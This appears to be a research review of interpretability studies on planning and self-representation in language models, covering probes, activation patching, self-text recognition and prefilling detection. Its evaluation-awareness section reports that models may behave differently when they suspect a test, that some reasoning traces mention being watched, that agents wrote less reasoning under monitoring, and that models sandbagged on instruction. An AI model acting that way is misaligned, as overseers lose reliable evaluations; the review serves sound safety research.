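After "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J-6B, an open language model with 28 layers, writes "New York City". In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested whether the activations at a token like "in" already reveal "York" as well as "New". They trained linear maps to predict the second token from these activations alone. At layer 14 the maps were right about 25% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that used only counts of neighbouring tokens. They also copied the activations at one layer into a run on an unrelated prompt and let GPT-J's remaining layers continue. With a prompt optimised for this task, GPT-J predicted the second token correctly more than 48% of the time.

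The 48% overstates what the activations contain, because the run on the unrelated prompt also received the correct next token, and "New" alone makes "York" a good guess. The linear maps, which had only the activations, beat the counts by about five points. Pal and colleagues also tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text.

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) proposes two explanations for such results. In "pre-caching", the network computes something because it will help with later tokens, even though it doesn't help with the next one. In "breadcrumbs", the network computes only what the next token requires, and this happens to be useful later too. For example, the information that a building is in New York helps to predict both "New" and "York".

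Training can produce pre-caching because attention connects each position to the later ones. Let ℓⱼ be the prediction error at position j, and θᵢ the network's weights as it uses them at position i. Training adjusts these weights using the sum

∂ℓᵢ/∂θᵢ + ∂ℓᵢ₊₁/∂θᵢ + … + ∂ℓₙ/∂θᵢ

The first term improves the prediction at position i, and the others improve later predictions. Wu and colleagues trained a network using only the first term, a method they call myopic training. A network trained this way can leave breadcrumbs, but the training does not reward pre-caching.

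They first built a task that requires preparation. A two-layer transformer reads a series of random numbers x. At most positions it only has to repeat the current number, but occasionally it has to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten. This is easy if the first layer has already computed the sine at every position, and very hard if the second layer has to compute ten sines at once. Even when only 1% of positions required the sum, and most of the sines were therefore never needed, ordinary training led the network to compute them in advance. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 after myopic training and 1.26 for always answering zero.

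Ordinary text gave a different result. A small GPT-2 network had an error of 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training, while a version that couldn't use earlier positions had an error of 5.33. The myopic network therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of the earlier text. In another family of models, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size, up to 2.8 billion parameters, so GPT-2 is a poor guide to today's much larger models. But *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* also found support for breadcrumbs in Google's Gemma 2. A linear map that predicted tokens up to five positions further ahead relied less on pre-cached features than on features that directly help predict the next token.

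How far ahead a transformer prepares seems to depend on the task. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (*Internal Planning in Language Models*, 2025) compressed a transformer's computations before its first output into codes, and measured how much information the codes contained about the tokens that followed. When the transformer wrote strings from an artificial grammar, the codes mainly contained information about the next few tokens. When it had to find a path, they also contained a comparatively large amount about later steps. This makes sense, because the first step of a path is right only if the rest leads to the goal.

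Even pre-caching is not yet a self-model, because in pretraining the network learns to prepare for what someone else's text will say.

### Choosing a rhyme

Rhyme is a good test of planning because a writer who ignores it until the last word will often get stuck. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced the computation inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it chose a rhyme word before writing the line. Their method requires training large additional networks. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), Ma and Rui used methods that need less compute to look for the same behavior in 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families.

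Ma and Rui trained linear probes to predict the last word of a couplet's second line from the activations at the line break, before the model had written any of that line. A typical prompt contained the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and the model might continue "and hoped that dawn would end the night."

Similar control probes trained on ordinary text became steadily less accurate for tokens further ahead, and at eight tokens they did no better than guessing the most frequent tokens. The rhyme probes did far better, even though the rhyme word came eight tokens after the line break on average. However, the comparison favors the rhyme probes, because the first line already narrows the rhyme word down to a few candidates. A probe that could detect "fright" at the line break could guess "night" even if the model had not predicted it.

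The probes at the line break also did better than probes at the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, this difference grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. In the other two families, only the largest models showed it clearly.

To test whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui ran each model on a second prompt that ended in "fear" instead of "fright". They copied activations from this run into the first one, either at the last word or at the line break, and counted how often the new line rhymed with "fear". One successful edit produced "and hoped that someone would appear." The table shows the results for five pairs of prompts with all layers copied at once.

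| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information at the line break. When Ma and Rui edited one layer at a time, edits at the last word stopped working at around layer 30, just as edits at the line break began to work. Five attention heads carry most of the information from the last word to the line break. Changing only what these heads brought to the line break produced the new rhyme in 57% of cases, compared with 63% for replacing all the activations there at the best layer. The other models apparently use the activations at "fright" when they generate the rhyming word, even where a probe can read the rhyme at the line break.

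Gemma's result shows that the line break holds the required sound, but not that the model has settled on a word, because "appear", "near" and "tear" would all have counted as successes. The need to rhyme with "fear" is also already set by the prompt. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski et al., 2026) cites a stricter definition by Hanna and Ameisen, who count a representation as planning only if it affects both the later word and the words that lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen found planning of this kind for couplets even in mid-sized models. The two results are compatible, since a model could meet this standard without storing anything at the line break.

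### Length, success and later behaviour

Other probes predict properties of the whole answer. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025), Dong, Zhou and colleagues trained simple probes on the activations for a prompt to predict the answer's length, the number of reasoning steps, a character's choices in a story, the option picked in a multiple-choice question, and how confident and factually consistent the answer would be. They report that the probes achieved "non-trivial" accuracy and conclude that models plan part of the response as soon as they have processed the prompt. But the prompt's wording is often enough to predict these properties. A request for twenty examples will get a longer answer than a request for one, so to support that conclusion, the probes need to beat a predictor that uses only the words of the prompt.

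*How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for answer length. When Llama-3.1-8B solved school maths problems, always guessing the median length gave an average error of 58.7 tokens. A regression on the prompt's words and length reduced the error to 50.5 tokens, and a linear probe at the end of the prompt reduced it to 42.3. No predictor at that point could be perfect, because repeated answers to the same problem differed from their median length by about 35 tokens.

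The estimate also improves as the model writes. A probe that read the activations at every token had an average error of 36.6 tokens, while counting down from the first estimate gave an error of 44.0. The probe beat the countdown by more than one token in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset.

In a smaller Qwen model, the estimate rose by an average of 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait", which often introduces a correction. It hardly changed at comparable positions without this word. The rise may reflect that the model expected more work, but the probe may just have learned that "Wait" precedes long continuations.

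Merzouk and colleagues then added the probe's direction to Llama's activations at layer 24. The average answer ranged from 155 to 283 tokens depending on the sign and size of the edit, compared with 227 without it. They didn't try random directions, and they say the experiment doesn't show that the model normally uses the estimate. A direction that makes the end-of-text token less likely would also lengthen answers.

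*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used linear probes at the end of the prompt to predict whether a model would solve a maths problem. The scores below give the probability that a predictor ranks a problem the model solves above one it fails, so 0.5 is chance. The Qwen models had one attempt at each problem. GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort, answered each problem five times, and its most common answer was graded.

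| Model | Problems solved | Probe | Words of the prompt | Length of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 72% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 87% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 91% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 92% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The probe was usually the better predictor, although prompt length did better for one model. Success became harder to predict as GPT-OSS reasoned more, perhaps because the outcome then depends more on reasoning that hasn't happened yet. A nonlinear probe still reached 0.76 at high reasoning effort, so some of the information may still be present but harder for a linear probe to read.

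Lugoloobi and colleagues also used competition problems whose difficulty for students was known. Probes on the model's activations recovered both the students' difficulty and the model's own success rate, and the probe for the model's success predicted its failures better than the students' difficulty did. So the activations contain information about the model's success beyond how hard the problems are for people. But other language models may do badly on the same problems, so a better test would be whether a model's activations predict its own success better than another model's activations do.

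They used the probes to assign each problem to one of several models, and matched the best model's accuracy on one benchmark at about 70% lower cost. But an outside program used the information, and they did not edit the activations, so this doesn't show whether the models use it themselves.

Kortukov and colleagues studied what four reasoning models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, would do after writing out their reasoning. The six behaviours included complying with a harmful request, following an instruction hidden in a document and siding with a user who was in the wrong. After every sentence of reasoning, they had the model finish the text ten times and counted how often the behaviour occurred. Small differences in wording mattered; in one example, the model complied 70% of the time after starting with "Okay, so I need to" and 40% after "Alright, so I need to".

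Linear probes on the activations at the end of each sentence were 64% to 91% accurate, depending on the model and behaviour, at predicting whether the behaviour was more likely than not to occur. Their probability estimates were also more accurate than random guesses or the dataset average. These are weak baselines, because the text of the reasoning so far may already indicate whether the behaviour will occur. A classifier given only that text would be a fairer comparison.

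A second set of probes, trained to recognise the behaviour in finished answers, was much worse at predicting it from early reasoning. The signs that a model will comply therefore differ from the signs that it has complied. In safety monitoring, a probe that detects a behaviour well may give little warning of it.

Kortukov and colleagues used their probes to control the models without editing activations. At each step, the model wrote several candidate sentences, and a program kept the one with the highest or lowest predicted probability of the behaviour. This method lowered one model's rate of compliance from 70% to 29%, or raised it to 90%. The result confirms that the predictions are useful, but because the program chose the sentences, the result doesn't show that the model uses the same information to produce the behaviour.

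### This answer or answers in general

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering "yes" to a question. That probability is its disposition, but each run ends in one answer. At the end of the prompt, the activations can at most represent the disposition, because the program hasn't yet made the random choices that separate the runs. As the model writes, the text makes one answer more likely, and a probe can increasingly predict the answer in that run. If the program always picks the most likely token, there is only one possible run, so the disposition and the answer in that run no longer differ.

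The probes for remaining length are meant to predict the length of the current run, though at the end of the prompt they can only estimate a typical length. Kortukov and colleagues' probes estimate how runs that share the same beginning will turn out. Neither is evidence that a model represents a lasting trait, such as a tendency to comply across many kinds of request. To provide that evidence, a probe would have to work on new kinds of prompts and track the trait when further training changes it.

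Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, further trained a copy of a reasoning model to predict, from a single run of the original model, how often that model would give the same answer if it ran again. For Qwen3.5-2B, the trained copy's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the true frequencies. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, predicting Qwen's answers from the same text, reached 0.22 and 0.27.

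This shows that the text contains information that other models miss, but not that the original model represents its own consistency. Levy and colleagues ran two further tests on another model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. When they left OLMo's weights unchanged and trained only a small predictor on its activations, the correlation was 0.475. A network of the same design that started from random weights and learned only from the text reached 0.477, and the fully trained forecaster reached 0.568. The text alone therefore worked about as well as OLMo's activations, as one would expect if those activations contained nothing special about OLMo. The evidence isn't decisive, because the activations did slightly better on another measure of correlation, 0.552 to 0.504.

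### The path not taken

A planner may also consider options that it rejects. The chess network Leela represents a winning line even when it plays a different move, but alternatives are easy to label on a chessboard. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) looked for rejected options in Gemma-4-31B, a language model from Google. Each prompt lists rules that form two routes, A and B, with rewards at their ends, and the model has to answer with the letter of the better route. Sion probed the activations just before the answer for a state on the rejected route, counting only prompts that the model answered correctly.

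Sion first planned to probe for the last state on the rejected route. But in all 300 pilot prompts, this was the state with the lowest reward, so finding it didn't require following the rules. Sion switched to the state two steps along the route and built pairs of prompts in which this state changed but the correct choice didn't. The probe had to pick the right state from six candidates in both prompts in a pair, which random guessing would achieve 2.8% of the time.

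Sion fixed the method in advance and tested it once, on 293 pairs. The probe was right in 2.0% of them, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used seven simple features of the text and the model's choice.

The probe was partly at fault. It couldn't identify even those states on the chosen route that were explicit in the prompt, because it represented each candidate by fixed vectors for its name, which contain no information about the prompt. When Sion instead used the activations where each candidate appears in the prompt, the success rate on pairs rose to about 69%.

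This result is weaker evidence than it first appeared, because a probe could infer the answer from the chosen route. Suppose that route A passes through K and route B through M, and no other state is two steps from the start. If the model chooses A and a probe can recognise K, it can find M by elimination without any information about route B. A control that used this method was right in 82% of pairs, more than the probe that tested for M directly.

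In the repaired design, each route forks. On the rejected route, one branch might lead through M to a reward and the other through N to a dead end of the same length. The second prompt in each pair swaps the roles of M and N, while the correct choice, the chosen route and the list of candidates stay the same. Both prompts introduce M and N before stating the rules that differ. A transformer's activations depend only on the text so far, so the activations at these introductions are identical in both prompts. A decoder given only these activations and the model's choice must give the same answer for both prompts, so it can't be right more than half the time.

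Sion also had to correct the scoring. The original plan was to count a pair only if both answers were right, with chance set at 25%. But a decoder that guesses, and always gives the two prompts different answers, gets both right in half of the pairs. Sion therefore scored each prompt separately, against a chance level of 50%.

In the first round, the new probe failed a basic check on the chosen route, so its failure on the rejected route meant little. After training on more examples, it picked out the first state on the chosen route from twelve candidates 88.6% of the time. It also had 75.6% accuracy in identifying which branch of the chosen route continued. For the rejected route, its accuracy was 52.1%, which is not significantly different from guessing (p = 0.18).

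This null result doesn't show that the model had no representation of the rejected route, for several reasons:

- The probe could find only one kind of pattern, at one token and one layer. Sion chose the layer because the first state on the chosen route was easy to read there, and the rejected route may be easier to read elsewhere.
- The model can attend to the rules again whenever it needs them, so it may never gather the details of a route at the last token.
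- The uncertainty range for the accuracy runs from 48.0% to 55.7%, which leaves room for a small effect. Sion estimated that a new test with 600 groups of prompts would detect an advantage of two percentage points only about 35% of the time, and decided not to run it.
- When the rules that differed came before the mentions of M and N, accuracy rose to 70.3%. The activations for M and N alone gave only 44.5%, so the probe needed to combine them with those at the last token.

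The model may also not need to represent the rejected route by the time it answers. To choose between A and B, it needs to represent which route has the higher reward, but not the names of the states along the way. A simple probe could read the difference in rewards well. Even a positive result would not have shown that the model simulated the route step by step, since it could find the right branch by working backwards from the reward.

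As Sion describes it, *Internal Planning in Language Models*, by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, did find that a model's compressed activations preserved information about correct continuations it didn't write, in several tasks. This doesn't contradict Sion's own finding. The unused continuations were correct, so a network that predicts text had to give them some probability, whereas Sion's rejected routes were worse than the chosen ones. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also used the network's computation over the whole prompt, while Sion's probe relied on the last token. Applying both methods to the same prompts would show which difference matters.

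## Do language models represent their own part in a conversation?

Every token a language model writes becomes part of its next input, alongside text from users, documents and other programs. Telling these apart could help the model because its own guesses are not evidence about hidden facts, as in the example with the prize and the frog. But a transformer keeps no separate record of having produced a token. If a developer types the same words into the model's turn, the activations are the same. The model can only use the markers that indicate whose turn it is and the text itself, including how well it fits what the model would have written.

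### Claims of authorship

In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) asked a small post-trained model from Meta whether it had written various summaries and continuations. On four datasets, the model gave "yes" a higher probability for its own text than for a human's between 52% and 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The base model, which had no post-training, stayed close to 50%.

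In another test, the model had to pick its own text from a pair. At first it could often tell its text from that of other AI models, but largely because its texts were longer. When the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same length, the model mostly lost this ability, though it could still tell its own text from human writing. It seems to have recognised the writing of AI assistants in general more than its own writing in particular.

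To find a direction for authorship, Ackerman and Panickssery took 290 pairs of texts that the model had judged correctly and subtracted its average activations for human texts from those for its own. They also removed the parts of the result that represented answers such as "yes" or "me". Adding this direction around layer 16 could make the model claim to have written practically any text, and subtracting it could make the model deny writing practically any text. Removing the direction reduced the share of texts the model claimed from about 50% to under 30%. Adding it at layer 16 had no effect on an unrelated yes-or-no question, so the direction does not simply mean "yes".

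Adding the direction only to the tokens of the text under judgment, not to the answer token, made the model more likely to claim that text as its own, even when it had to choose between two texts. So the edit changed how the model represented the text as well as what it answered.

It is less clear what the direction represents. The texts with the highest values along it were cheerful and conversational, and those with the lowest were unpleasant or technical. Post-training encourages the first kind of writing and discourages the second, so "sounds like an assistant" would describe the direction about as well as "mine". The base model's activations also had higher values for the self-written texts, but its answers did not depend on them.

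More capable models don't always do better when asked directly who wrote a text. *Know Thyself?* (2025) found that some models hardly ever claimed a text they had written, and that only four or five ever named themselves when asked which model was the author. In a pilot study reported in *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote German chat messages and later judged whether a human or an AI had written each one. With any of five prompts, GPT-5.4 attributed at most 7% of its own messages to an AI, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%.

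A model's activations may contain information that its answers don't reflect. In six open models, Laubrock's linear probes separated human from AI texts well, but the models' answers did not and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. A classifier using only short sequences of words also separated them well, so the probes may have picked up vocabulary that the models had never linked to authorship.

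### The assistant's turn

Developers mark each message in a conversation as coming from the system, the user or the assistant. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same text in each of these roles and compared the resulting activations in 25 open models. In 13 models, the activations for the assistant version were distinct from those for the other two. Seven of these 13 also attributed assistant messages to themselves when asked who wrote them, and none of the other 12 did. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 when the text was in the assistant's turn and at most 0.07 when it was elsewhere.

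The researchers then edited the eight directions at each layer that best separated assistant from user messages. When they set an assistant message's values along these directions to those of the user version, the rate of "you" fell to 0.07 or less in every model they edited. The reverse edit raised this rate for user messages, though only slightly in some cases.

Another test used a guessing game in which nobody asks who wrote a message. The writer of a message says they have chosen a secret number. If the message is in the assistant's turn, the model should invite guesses, and if it is in the user's turn, the model should make one. In models that could play the game, the edits shifted which role the model took. The edits had almost no effect on questions where the source didn't matter, such as multiplying two numbers.

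This is strong evidence that some models represent whose turn a message belongs to and use that information for more than one purpose. But the markers label each turn, and the text in the assistant's turn need not come from the model. As with "mine" in Othello-GPT, anyone following the record could work out the label, though a chat model's own output does go in the assistant's turn.

### Less uncertainty about its own text

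Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for recognition in a model's predictions, without asking it anything. They measured entropy, the uncertainty in a prediction:

H = −Σ p ln p

The entropy is a sum over all possible next tokens, measured in nats. If a model gives "blue" a probability of 0.9 and "grey" 0.1 after "The sky is", the entropy is 0.325 nats. It is 0.693 nats if both have a probability of 0.5, and zero if one has a probability of 1.

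In post-trained models, entropy was three to four times lower on text the model had generated itself (on-policy text) than on other text. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on web pages. But web pages differ from chat answers in subject, format and style as well as authorship.

In a second experiment, five post-trained models from different developers answered the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work. Each model then processed all five sets of answers in the assistant's turn. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If one model's writing were easier to predict, all five should have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers. The pattern also held when all the models were told to write as a pirate or a scientist. But the gap between a model's own answers and the others' was much smaller than the gap in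 the comparison with web pages, at 0.1 to 0.4 nats for models with around 70 billion parameters. It was smaller in smaller models and essentially absent in those with about 2 billion parameters.

In Llama, assistant formatting and self-written text independently lowered entropy. In its base model, formatting had only a modest effect and authorship had none. But the post-trained version wrote the answers, so the base model was not tested on its own text. The experiment with OLMo-3-32B, an open model with released versions from each stage of training, is fairer because each version processed text it had generated.

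| Latest training stage | What the model learns from | Is entropy lower on its own text than on other models' text? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Ordinary text | No |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | Only in the assistant's turn |
| Preference training | Pairs of better and worse answers | Yes, in the assistant's turn, the user's turn and without markers |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards for answers that a program can check | Yes, with a larger gap in all three |

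The effect appeared before the last training stage, the only one in which OLMo learned from answers it was generating at the time. G. and Lindsey had not expected this. They suggest that training a model only on the assistant's turns, or on answers selected for quality, may be enough to produce the effect, because it makes the model more confident about that kind of text.

### How surprise affects uncertainty

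The surprise of a token is S = −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to it. In the example, "blue" has a surprise of 0.105 and "grey" has a surprise of 2.303. If a model samples from its own predictions, the average surprise equals the entropy of those predictions. Another writer's text will usually contain more tokens to which the model assigned low probability than the model's own samples do.

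To measure how surprise affects the next prediction, G. and Lindsey added one token to a fixed text, choosing tokens the model had ranked as more or less likely. They then compared the new entropy H′ with the old one and found roughly

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a(S − H) / H + β

The fraction on the right is the token's excess surprise. It is −0.68 for "blue" and 6.1 for "grey", so "blue" tends to make the model more certain about what follows, while "grey" tends to make it less certain.

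The sensitivity a was similar for the post-trained model in chats, the same model on web text, and the base model on web text. The constant β was close to zero on web text but strongly negative in chats, where entropy fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. However, all the chat measurements used the first token of an answer. That token may narrow down what follows more than a word in the middle of a web page does, which could explain part of the difference.

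The base model already has the basic mechanism. When it wrote text at a low temperature, which makes it pick likely tokens, its entropy fell as the text went on, but at normal temperature its entropy stayed about the same.

G. and Lindsey also found a representation of surprise in the activations. They grouped activations by how surprising the latest token was and averaged each group. The averages lay along a curve. Moving the activations towards the high-surprise end raised the entropy of the output, and moving them towards the low-surprise end reduced it.

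The output's entropy was also decodable from the activations, but editing its representation had little effect. Steering the represented entropy across a range of 0.93 nats changed the actual entropy by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 on web text. These edits covered fewer layers than those for surprise, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the model's uncertainty seems to depend much more on its representation of surprise than on its representation of entropy.

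Another result suggests that the activations also separate the model's own text from other text. The direction for surprise when the assistant's turns contained the model's own answers was nearly perpendicular to the direction when they contained another model's, and the same was true for entropy. However, the other model, Qwen-2.5-3B, was much smaller, so the activations may have reflected the quality or style of its answers.

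### Topic commitment and prefilled answers

The researchers next gave Llama open-ended requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 answers to each. The post-trained model repeatedly chose the same few topics, while the base model's choices varied more. G. and Lindsey conclude that the post-trained model commits to a topic before it writes the first token.

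In one test, researchers wrote the start of the model's answer, a technique called prefilling. After the words "Haggis is", the post-trained model's entropy over the next few hundred tokens was higher when the request was to think of a food than when it was to describe haggis. The same happened for all eight subjects, from sports to philosophers. The pattern reversed in the base model, perhaps because the prefilled words narrowed down an open request.

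The result is consistent with a conflict with a planned topic, but surprise alone could also explain it. "Haggis" is a surprising start to an answer when the request is for any food, but an expected one when the request is for haggis. Surprise raises entropy whether or not the model has planned a topic.

In the last experiment, the model had to report prefilling explicitly. Its instructions stated that there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its answer, and asked it to finish the answer and then give a verdict. G. and Lindsey intervened on the cache, the stored results for earlier tokens that attention reads at later positions. They replaced the part belonging to the user's request with the corresponding part from a different request:

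- The model wrote an answer about a food of its choice, without any prefilled text. After the researchers swapped in the cache for "Describe haggis", it reported that its answer had a prefilled beginning. They could produce such false reports for all eight subjects, though the right moment for the swap varied.
- The model received "Haggis is" after the open request and correctly detected the prefilled text. Swapping in the cache for "Describe haggis" made it stop reporting this. Across five subjects, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict had been between 0.56 and 0.99. It fell below 0.01 in four of them and to 0.16 in the fifth.

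The swap worked even when it was made after the answer was complete, just before the model began to analyse it. So the model makes the comparison when it produces a verdict, rather than reusing one computed while writing the answer.

The researchers then split the effect of the swap into two parts. The part along the directions for surprise and entropy did not change the verdict, while the rest had the full effect. Explicit detection therefore uses a different mechanism from the one that links surprise to uncertainty. This may explain why Ackerman and Panickssery found almost no relation between perplexity, a measure of average surprise, and a model's claims of authorship. The correlations were 0.16 or less, and in most comparisons the model would have done better by relying on perplexity alone.

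G. and Lindsey interpret the swap as replacing the model's stored intention, but it also replaces the question. After the swap, an answer about pizza follows a request to describe haggis, and any reader could see the mismatch. Activations at the user's request, like any from before the answer, can also represent only which topics the model tends to choose, not its choice in a particular run. Giving the altered conversations to a different model would show whether the verdict depends on information only the first model has. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes experiments with prefilled text, and concludes that models check this text against activations from before the answer.

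### Recognition without action

G. and Lindsey interpret their results as a shift from simulation to "enaction". A pretrained model predicts what some character would write, but on their reading, a post-trained model treats the assistant's words as its own actions, which affect what it will read next. Several simpler explanations account for much of the same evidence.

One possible explanation is familiarity with a writing style. Post-training makes a model very good at predicting one assistant's writing, and it could predict that writing confidently even if it hadn't produced it. This could explain why five assistants each had the lowest entropy on their own answers, but only if each has its own style, not just a general assistant style. Researchers could test this by training one model on another's answers and checking whose text it then predicts with the lowest entropy.

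Low surprise explains less about when a model explicitly claims to have written a text. Asvin G. (2026) found in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had very low entropy on famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence but almost never claimed to have written them. It claimed to have written its own summaries with a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88, and it claimed its base model's summaries about as often.

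In the same study, Llama wrote summaries in the style of various characters and then, as the ordinary assistant, judged whether it had written them. It claimed 89% of the librarian's summaries but only 5% of the pirate's, although it had written both. Across 22 characters, the more the assistant's entropy on a text exceeded the character's, the less often Llama claimed the text (a correlation of −0.81). Llama therefore seems to judge whether the assistant would write a text rather than whether its own network produced it. All of this evidence is correlational.

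The claim about actions needs evidence that a model uses recognition to treat its own words differently from someone else's. In the example of the prize and the frog, the model would have to stay uncertain about the prize after choosing a box at random. None of these experiments tests anything similar. Falling entropy could even mean the opposite, that the model grows more confident because it treats its own earlier statements as evidence.

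The evidence best supports a more limited conclusion, that post-trained models represent how surprising a text is to them and that this affects how certain their next predictions are. Surprise depends on what the model predicted, so it is a fact about the model as well as the text. But base models use it too, and it helps predict any author's text, since text that has been predictable so far often stays predictable.

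G. and Lindsey acknowledge that they don't know how a model determines whether text is its own, or how surprise changes its uncertainty. They ran some experiments only on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, used simple prompts, and included no models near the current frontier. They also did not test agents, whose own text alternates with files, search results and the output of other programs. Distinguishing a model's own text from other text matters most for agents, because a document they read can contain hidden instructions.

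### Beliefs about being tested

A model's situation also includes whether it is helping a real user or being tested. Researchers call the ability to tell the difference evaluation awareness. This ability matters for safety because a model might behave well only when it represents the situation as a test.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, tested whether Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct represents the difference between tests and real use. They built probes by subtracting one average activation from another, for example the average for a "no" answer from the average for a "yes" answer when the model was asked whether it was being evaluated. Their preferred probe ranked a test prompt above a prompt from real use 82% of the time. Ranking by random directions gave 52%, by prompt length 58%, and by number of special characters 60%. However,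 they chose the best of 80 layers by its score on this same dataset, which inflates the probe's score.

The probe also classified many existing tests for deception as tests. It flagged every prompt in one about insider trading, but only 37% of those in another dataset. It tended to mistake real users' maths questions for tests when they looked like benchmark problems, which suggests that it relied partly on form.

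Steering gave little evidence that the model uses the directions the probes found. Nguyen and colleagues instructed the model to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probes recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence to the prompt indicating that the model was in real use recovered 83%. So information about deployment can change the model's behaviour, but it doesn't seem to do so through the probes' directions.

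Later work applied the same method more widely. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) compared models of different sizes, and *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) examined every layer of 11 models from three families. Both tested their probes on the dataset that Nguyen and colleagues used, so the probes may be responding to features peculiar to that dataset.

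*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) argues that prompt layout is a serious problem for probes of evaluation awareness. Test prompts usually have the fixed layout of a benchmark, while real requests are conversational. Under stricter controls, the probes mainly tracked the layout and failed on free-form prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) addresses this kind of concern with 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic. One prompt in each pair presents the task as a request for help and the other as a test. This removes the layout as a clue, but a probe could still learn to recognise words such as "benchmark".

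Even a perfect probe of this kind might detect only a fact about the text. Laubrock cites work that tracked such a representation through one model's training and found that it was already present in the base model and that supervised fine-tuning strengthened it. Distinguishing exam questions from conversations helps a base model predict what comes next, because different text follows each. To represent that it is itself being tested, a model would also have to connect the kind of text to its own situation.

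Recent models often make this connection in words. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before their release, published its findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in 96% of the runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

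These findings are good evidence that models take the possibility of a test into account, at least in writing. They don't show which activations carry the information, or how often it affects behaviour when the model doesn't mention it. The 96% rate also doesn't measure accuracy, because a model that raised the possibility just as often with real users would not be distinguishing tests from real use.

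Anthropic has tried to examine more than the written reasoning. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator used interpretability tools to study transcripts of simulated audits, and a judge scored how clearly the readouts connected awareness of a test to a choice the model made. The score passed Anthropic's threshold in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. A high score does not show that the awareness caused the choice, and cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

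## Do self-reports draw on internal representations of the self?

A language model can describe itself accurately without examining itself. When it writes that it is a transformer, it may only be repeating what it learned in training. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* counts a report as introspection only if it depends causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. This dependence must also be internal, which means it can't run through the model's own output. If researchers steer a model to keep writing about the sea, and it notices this by rereading its answers, its report isn't introspection because another reader could notice the same thing.

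Researchers therefore look for privileged access, meaning information about itself that a model can use but an outsider who sees only its inputs and outputs cannot. A model can pass some tests for this without having such access. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct saw sentences with labels computed from its own activations and had to predict the labels of new sentences. Linear probes that received only the sentences' initial word vectors did at least as well. When the labels came from an arbitrary direction unrelated to the meaning of the text, the model did little better than it would have by always giving the most common label.

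### Predicting one's own answers

A stricter test compares a model's predictions about itself with those of other models given the same evidence. According to Lindsey's summary, Binder and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and fine-tuned others to predict that model's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the others did.

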